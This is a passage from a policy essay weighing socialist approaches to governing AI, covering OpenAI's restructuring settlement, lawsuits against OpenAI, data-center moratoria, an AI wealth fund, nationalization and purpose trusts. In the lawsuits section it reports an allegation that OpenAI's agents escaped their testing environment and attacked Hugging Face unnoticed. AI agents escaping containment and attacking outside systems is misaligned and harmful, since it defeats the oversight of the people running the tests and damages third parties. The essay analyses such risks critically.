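OpenAI's charter still includes the promise to stop competing with a safer rival. Not For Private Gain calls this an important concession but notes that OpenAI left the promise out of its certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding. California's agreement requires the company to publish the charter but doesn't specify who would decide whether a rival deserved help.

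### What the public gave up

Critics who say that OpenAI took charitable assets from the public have to show that the nonprofit received less than it lost. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) argues that the nonprofit gained, because it now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and is one of the best-funded charities ever. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2 percent of the company.

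But it also had the right to every dollar above the caps, which could have been worth far more. Suppose that the caps allowed investors and employees to take a total of C, and that the company eventually paid out V. Leaving aside the nonprofit's old 2 percent and its new warrant, the old structure would give it V − C once the caps were reached, and the new one gives it 0.26V. These are equal when

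V − C = 0.26V, or V ≈ 1.35C

If C were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would do better under the settlement unless the company paid out more than about $1.35 trillion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2.6 trillion under the settlement, compared with $9 trillion under the old structure. These figures are only illustrative because OpenAI has not disclosed the real caps.

The size of the public's loss depends on how valuable AGI turns out to be. Someone who regards AGI as hype has little reason to regret losing the profits above the caps and should think a 26 percent stake is a good price for them, whereas someone who expects AGI to do most of the world's work should think the public lost a huge amount of money. The left-wing critics most likely to call the deal theft often doubt that those profits will ever exist, although they can still object that a charity had no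 right to trade away its control.

The warrant reduces the possible loss by giving the foundation more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years. But Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better, and the foundation's committee decides whether a model is safe to release.

Some members of EyesOnOpenAI, the labor and nonprofit coalition behind the campaign, have since asked Bonta to reopen the matter. They want an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and a review of whether the foundation is really independent, according to the Economic Security Project.

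### Two lawsuits

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission and enriching themselves. He asked the court to remove both men, undo the for-profit structure and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. His role as the charity's defender was awkward because he had sought control of OpenAI before leaving its board in 2018 and now owned a competitor. During the trial in spring 2026, the judge ruled that existential risk was outside the case.

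On May 18 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't show that the conversion was proper. Musk said he would appeal.

Six months later California itself sued. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state names both the foundation and the company, and accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Bonta's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable", much as Richard Seymour did in *Jacobin*. Yet they also accuse OpenAI of missing signs that its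 agents had escaped the testing environment, which is what people who fear loss of control worry about.

The attack is a difficult test of the settlement Bonta had accepted a year earlier. The safety committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but these agents did their damage during testing, before any release. The committee can also oversee how OpenAI develops its models, so it had the authority to demand better containment. But its part-time directors would struggle to notice what hundreds of agents were doing when the company's own staff had not. The court has yet to rule on the state's allegations.

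Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, has used a trust as a restraint and has never had a nonprofit parent or a cap on returns. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, own no shares in the company and would gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's stock market listing in November 2026 added public investors who expect a return and gave employees shares they could more easily sell. Trustees who wanted to remove a popular chief executive would face pressure from investors and employees, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, and from a falling share price.

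## Socialist proposals for governing AI

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can restrain their companies only as long as investors and employees tolerate it. Few socialists expected such arrangements to work, but socialists disagree about what should replace private control. Some want to stop the most advanced AI, others want the public to own it, and a few want a different kind of AI.

The table compares six proposals by what each would probably do about job loss, concentrated power and loss of control.

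| Proposal | Job loss | Concentrated power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause on advanced models | Leaves existing systems at work | Stops the companies' main project but not their present business | Acts on it directly, if rivals stop too |
| Data-center moratorium | Slows automation but costs construction jobs | Gives communities leverage, but may favor companies that already own data centers | Slows larger training runs but leaves existing computers running |
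| Bargaining over deployment | Acts on it directly where workers have unions | Gives workers a say | Reaches laboratories only if their own staff organize |
| Social wealth fund | Replaces some income | Takes half the owners' stock | Depends on how the fund's managers vote |
| Public ownership | Lets the government set the pace | Moves power to the state | Removes the profit motive but not rivalry between states |
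| Refusal | Protects some workplaces and classrooms | Cuts revenue if enough people join | Does little about models in training |

### Freezes and a lawsuit

The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence has little chance without a mass movement behind it. In *Freeze AI!* (2026), published in *The Nation*, Garrison Lovely takes as a model the early-1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Neither government adopted a freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

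Because the campaigners asked both sides to stop, they could answer the charge that they would disarm only their own side. Supporters of an American ban on superintelligence will need a similar answer about China. Verification is also harder for them, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not what a data center is computing.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

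The plaintiffs treat extinction talk as an admission, whereas the "criti-hype" critics treat it as advertising. But since 2004, private plaintiffs under the state's main unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the catastrophe has not happened. An order against five American companies also would not bind anyone in China. Even a complete victory would leave the companies privately owned, so a socialist could support the suit only to gain time.

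### Data centers as leverage

In April, weeks after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-center moratorium, *Jacobin* published essays for and against it. One of them, *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control. AI companies need land, power lines and local permits, and people can withhold these without waiting for Congress. The essay describes conservative farmers in Michigan, suburban homeowners in Missouri and teenagers in Georgia as the working-class coalition that many on the left have always dreamed of.

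Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls a moratorium on new data centers "a terrible idea" and compares it to the politics of homeowners who block any building near them. It warns that people who support a moratorium to stop the concentration of wealth will probably make it worse. That could well happen, because a moratorium would make existing data centers more valuable, and the largest technology companies own or rent many of them. A city or university that wanted to run its own models might have to pay those companies more for computing power.

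A ten-year moratorium could protect existing owners from competition, while a one-year halt that ended in a strong law would do them little good. Supporters therefore need to say what would end a moratorium. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill asks for safeguards that ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people", as quoted in Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both sides could argue for years about wording this vague. A more useful provision would require the Department of Energy to publish financial, environmental and operational data on data centers, which communities could use in their own negotiations.

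Other socialists want to use the anger about data centers to pursue larger goals. Liza Featherstone, in Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026), thinks the left can lead the opposition because mainstream politicians depend on big donors, and she links the fight to demands for publicly owned electricity. After the midterms, Aziz Huq argued in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) that states should make technology firms bear the social costs of their speculative building. Such a charge would do more to protect people's electric bills than to slow AI down, because companies that can afford it can still build.

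A moratorium on building data centers would do little to prevent loss of control in the short run. Large data centers take years to build, so a halt now would mainly affect later models. It also wouldn't stop agents running on existing computers, as OpenAI's were when they attacked Hugging Face.

### The people who build them

Construction workers have the most to lose from a moratorium. In Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), Ginny Hogan cites an industry survey's estimate that about a third of data-center construction is union, three times the rate for construction as a whole. In April the building trades unions signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for their Stargate project, and about 700 union members are already working on its site in Michigan. In May the electricians' union asked its members to lobby Congress against any ban. Hogan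 observes that the jobs data centers create and the jobs AI threatens "largely belong to different sets of people".

The caption to Phillips's essay in *Jacobin* warns the left not to demonize "blue-collar laborers as class traitors". That accusation would be unfair as well as bad tactics, because a teacher whose pension fund owns shares in an AI company also gains from the boom, and nobody calls her a traitor. The labor journalist Hamilton Nolan notes, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, that unions and public pension funds have invested their members' savings in corporations whose profits often come at workers' expense.

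*It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers*, by the veteran union organizer Stephen Lerner, appeared in In These Times under a line telling unions to choose now "whether to be on the right side of history". An ironworker with a mortgage may reasonably ask who will pay it. She is more likely to listen to Erlich (2026), who argues in *Construction's Data Center Gamble* that the building trades should keep organizing instead of expecting the boom to solve their industry's problems. Hogan's figures support him, since data centers account for only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, although electricians probably depend on them more than that suggests.

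### Bargaining and refusal

Hogan's essay also suggests that construction unions could use their position to make demands about safety, job protection and profits. An article from The Real News Network proposes organizing workers at "key choke points in the data center supply chain". These workers could delay a project that office workers threatened by AI have no power to stop. But construction workers would lose much of this power once they finished the building.

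Paolo Natali sees a similar problem for everyone else. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, he argues that AI's displacement of workers will make organizing both harder and more necessary. How serious this is depends on how much work AI can take over. Nuno Teles, in Jacobin's *AI Isn't Coming for Our Jobs. It's Coming for Our Wages* (2026), rejects forecasts of a job apocalypse and expects employers to use AI to de-skill work and hold down pay. If he is right, bargaining will remain a good remedy, but it would fail against anything like Lovely's Obsoleting Machine.

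Some people on the left want nothing to do with AI. Evgeny Morozov (2024), a critic of the technology industry, called them "refuseniks" in *The AI We Deserve*, an essay that opened a *Boston Review* forum. He wrote that they see AI as a colonialist, racist and even eugenicist project that no reform can save. He contrasted them with "realists", who accept AI as it is and want more democratic oversight of how people use it.

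The People's Policy Project (2026), Matt Bruenig's left-wing think tank, responds to refusal of AI by arguing that everyone has to decide who should own the technology unless they think it so harmful that the government should ban it. Disliking AI doesn't help them decide. The think tank concedes that heavy use doesn't prove a product is worthwhile, since people also buy a great deal of alcohol. One person's refusal to use AI also doesn't stop a company from training a model with investors' money.

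### A share for everyone

On June 18, 2026, Sanders introduced his wealth fund bill. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the government would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate out their AI business, so that the public received a stake in it. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

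Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and says that paying out 5 percent a year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right for a population of about 340 million. But the People's Policy Project, which supports the plan, counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and a company made from Google's Gemini, and values the stock at just over $1 trillion. On that figure, the same payout would be about $150 a person, and neither amount would replace a lost salary.

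Nolan objects on political grounds that the fund would encourage Americans to think as investors instead of citizens. He lists four fears on the left: extreme inequality, mass job loss, damage to people's ability to think, and a superintelligence that enslaves humanity. The fund would reduce inequality by taking half the owners' stock. But it would also give the public a reason to overlook the other three, because the companies would earn more by automating jobs and building more powerful systems. He would tax and regulate the companies instead. He adds that a government that issues its own currency can pay people without owning shares, because inflation is what limits its spending.

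The People's Policy Project responds to a related objection, that a government with shares to protect would regulate too little. It says that opponents of public ownership also complain that governments regulate too much, and that the outcome depends on what officials want. It also thinks owners can act faster than regulators, who may wait years for a statute. This is a good answer about officials, but Nolan is worried about voters, who would receive a check each year and might punish a politician for shrinking it. He overlooks the commission's votes, which could block the release of a dangerous model. A fund that held shares for the public but could not pay dividends for ten years might meet both concerns, though it would be harder to win public support for it.

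In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security expert Bruce Schneier notes that AI billionaires seem open to such a plan and suspects they expect to get back more in favorable policy than they give up in stock. He suggests taxing their energy use, which would raise money without giving the public a reason to want higher share prices.

### From shares to nationalization

Support for public stakes in AI companies is broad. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent of respondents would make AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026) cites a poll showing significant support among Democratic voters for nationalizing AI. However, people may like the idea of a dividend more than that of a government-run AI laboratory.

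Socialists who want full nationalization give two different reasons. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies built AI by stealing humanity's collective work, and that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry after a crash, they should keep it. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The arguments lead to different timetables. A government that waits for a bailout gets the companies cheaply but leaves a dangerous technology in private hands until then, and even a financially healthy company can lose control of its models.

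Ackerman also writes that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because Anthropic's draft law would let regulators block a release only above that threshold. This is unfair because such a threshold determines when a special law applies and doesn't make smaller disasters legal. California's SB 53 uses a similar number.

Many progressives hesitate to give President Trump more power over AI. Trump has acquired government stakes in private companies, which Meyerson (2026) calls "self-magnifying socialism" on the model of Louis XIV. The People's Policy Project replies that Trump doesn't need to own a company to control it. It says that he shut down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any shares, and that his most significant act as a part owner was to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois. That record is reassuring about steel, but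 a president would have more reason to abuse his control of an AI company, because it holds millions of private conversations and could help him watch his opponents.

In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), Peter Dorman proposes purpose trusts as a form of social ownership that avoids the state. These trusts hold a company for a stated purpose instead of for the benefit of particular people. The clothing company Patagonia has had one since 2022. Several trusts with different purposes could own different AI projects. Dorman agrees with Sanders about the need to share the wealth, and argues that outside regulators can never catch up with how companies train their models. He avoids state ownership because voters choose representatives only every few years, and their influence is weak by the time a decision reaches the bureaucracy.

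OpenAI also had a public purpose, but compromised it when it needed investors' money. Dorman's trusts would therefore need funding that did not require growth. They could also race one another, since people who believe in their purpose may be as eager to get ahead as people who want a profit.

### A public laboratory in a race

Suppose Congress nationalizes the leading AI companies and merges them into one laboratory, while a rival state runs one that is a few months behind. Several of the pressures that have made companies reckless would disappear. The merged laboratory would not need to release products to attract investors, and its staff would have no shares to protect, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023. Researchers who used to compete could share what they learned about safety.

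The rival would still be there. Dorman counts a "perverse, zero-sum notion of patriotism" among the reasons to take AI away from private investors, but government officials are at least as likely to share it. Suppose they are deciding whether to delay a new model for six months of testing. They should delay if

a × C > b × R

C is the harm of losing control of the model, and a is how much the delay lowers the chance of that. R is the harm of letting the rival take the lead, and b is how much the delay raises the chance of that. If a is 2 percentage points and b is 30, they should wait only if falling behind would be less than one-fifteenth as bad as losing control.

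These numbers are invented, but they show what nationalization changes. A private company would also count its lost profits as a cost of delay and would bear only a small part of C. A public laboratory would have no profits to lose, unless voters expected a dividend, and the government would answer for the harm to the whole country. If C is extinction, the officials should nearly always wait. But they may doubt that the danger is real, or believe that a less careful rival will cause the same disaster anyway, and then a is close to zero. Public ownership changes neither belief. Better evidence could change the first, and an agreement with the rival could change the second and also reduce b.

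Nationalization could make such an agreement easier, because a government that runs every large laboratory in its country can promise to stop them all. It could also make mistakes harder to find. In 1983, Soviet engineers testing a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered that inserting its control rods could briefly increase its power. The designers said they would make changes, but had not made them when the same flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. The Soviet state, which owned the reactors and supervised their safety, kept their defects secret. An employee of a national AI laboratory who published a warning like Jacob Coxon's might go to prison.

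### New owners for the same machines

The most optimistic socialists expect public ownership to do much more than reduce danger. Aaron Bastani, a cofounder of the British outlet Novara Media, argued in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that technology is driving the prices of information, labor and energy toward zero. In his view, companies can't profit from abundance, so they create scarcity through patents and monopolies. A socialist government could instead provide housing, transport, health care and other services free to everyone, and machines would do most of the work. His five great crises of the century include mass unemployment from automation, climate change and aging populations, but not loss of control over AI. The fights over data centers suggest that machine labor will need a lot of land and electricity for some time.

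Bastani, like the Socialist Equality Party, thinks the main problem with AI is who owns it. Morozov criticizes this view in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. He argues that socialists treat technology as neutral, as if better institutions could simply put it to better use. He cites the historian David Noble, who showed that when there was more than one way to automate a factory, owners chose the one that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even when it was less efficient. Chatbots are also the result of choices, since a company decided that a language model should feel like someone to talk to in order to encourage certain kinds of use and attachment.

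Morozov mainly criticizes Aaron Benanav, whose essays in *New Left Review* propose a "multi-criterial economy". Benanav objects that capitalism pursues only profit and that Soviet-style socialism pursued only output. He wants a society to weigh several goods, such as free time, care, decent work and a healthy environment, without reducing them to one number. People would receive credits that they could spend but not trade. Firms would use a separate currency, points, which they could not keep as profit. Democratic Investment Boards would give out the points, using a public statistical system, the Data Matrix, to see how much each plan would sacrifice of the other goods. A publicly funded Free Sector would let artists and movements try out new ways of living.

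Morozov calls this proposal unusually detailed, but thinks it depends on people knowing what they value before they decide what to build. With AI, he argues, people form their values partly by using it. "Nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life", he writes, yet it is already changing what people think about teaching, authorship and intimacy. If a board ordered AI to be fair and balanced, he thinks the result would be "woke AI by democratic mandate", and would still feel as if someone else had designed it. He would rather fund many experiments, such as a city running models trained on its own documents under rules its residents set, or archivists building models for endangered languages.

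Benanav's proposal contains part of an answer, since he expects priorities to change through conflict and experience, and the Free Sector exists to feed new ideas into the boards' decisions. Morozov acknowledges this but says the boards would still apply values from outside, whereas many values emerge from designing and using things. He is probably right about schools and clinics, where teachers and nurses learn what a tool is good for by working with it.

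Morozov's *Boston Review* essay is more relevant to loss of control. He traces AI research's focus on reaching set goals to the military and corporate bureaucracies that funded it during the Cold War, and asks what computer scientists might have built without them. He is interested in curiosity and play rather than extinction, but the argument that AI could cause extinction is about systems that plan toward objectives, so AI that didn't plan this way would also be safer.

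Morozov's experimental method is less suited to that danger. He advises socialists to "try, fail, and try again", which works well for a city's housing model because residents can notice a bad one and replace it. Nobody could try again after permanently losing control of a superintelligence. Benanav's boards would be more useful. His firms could not save profits for an enormous training run, so a board that thought the run too dangerous could stop it by refusing to fund it.
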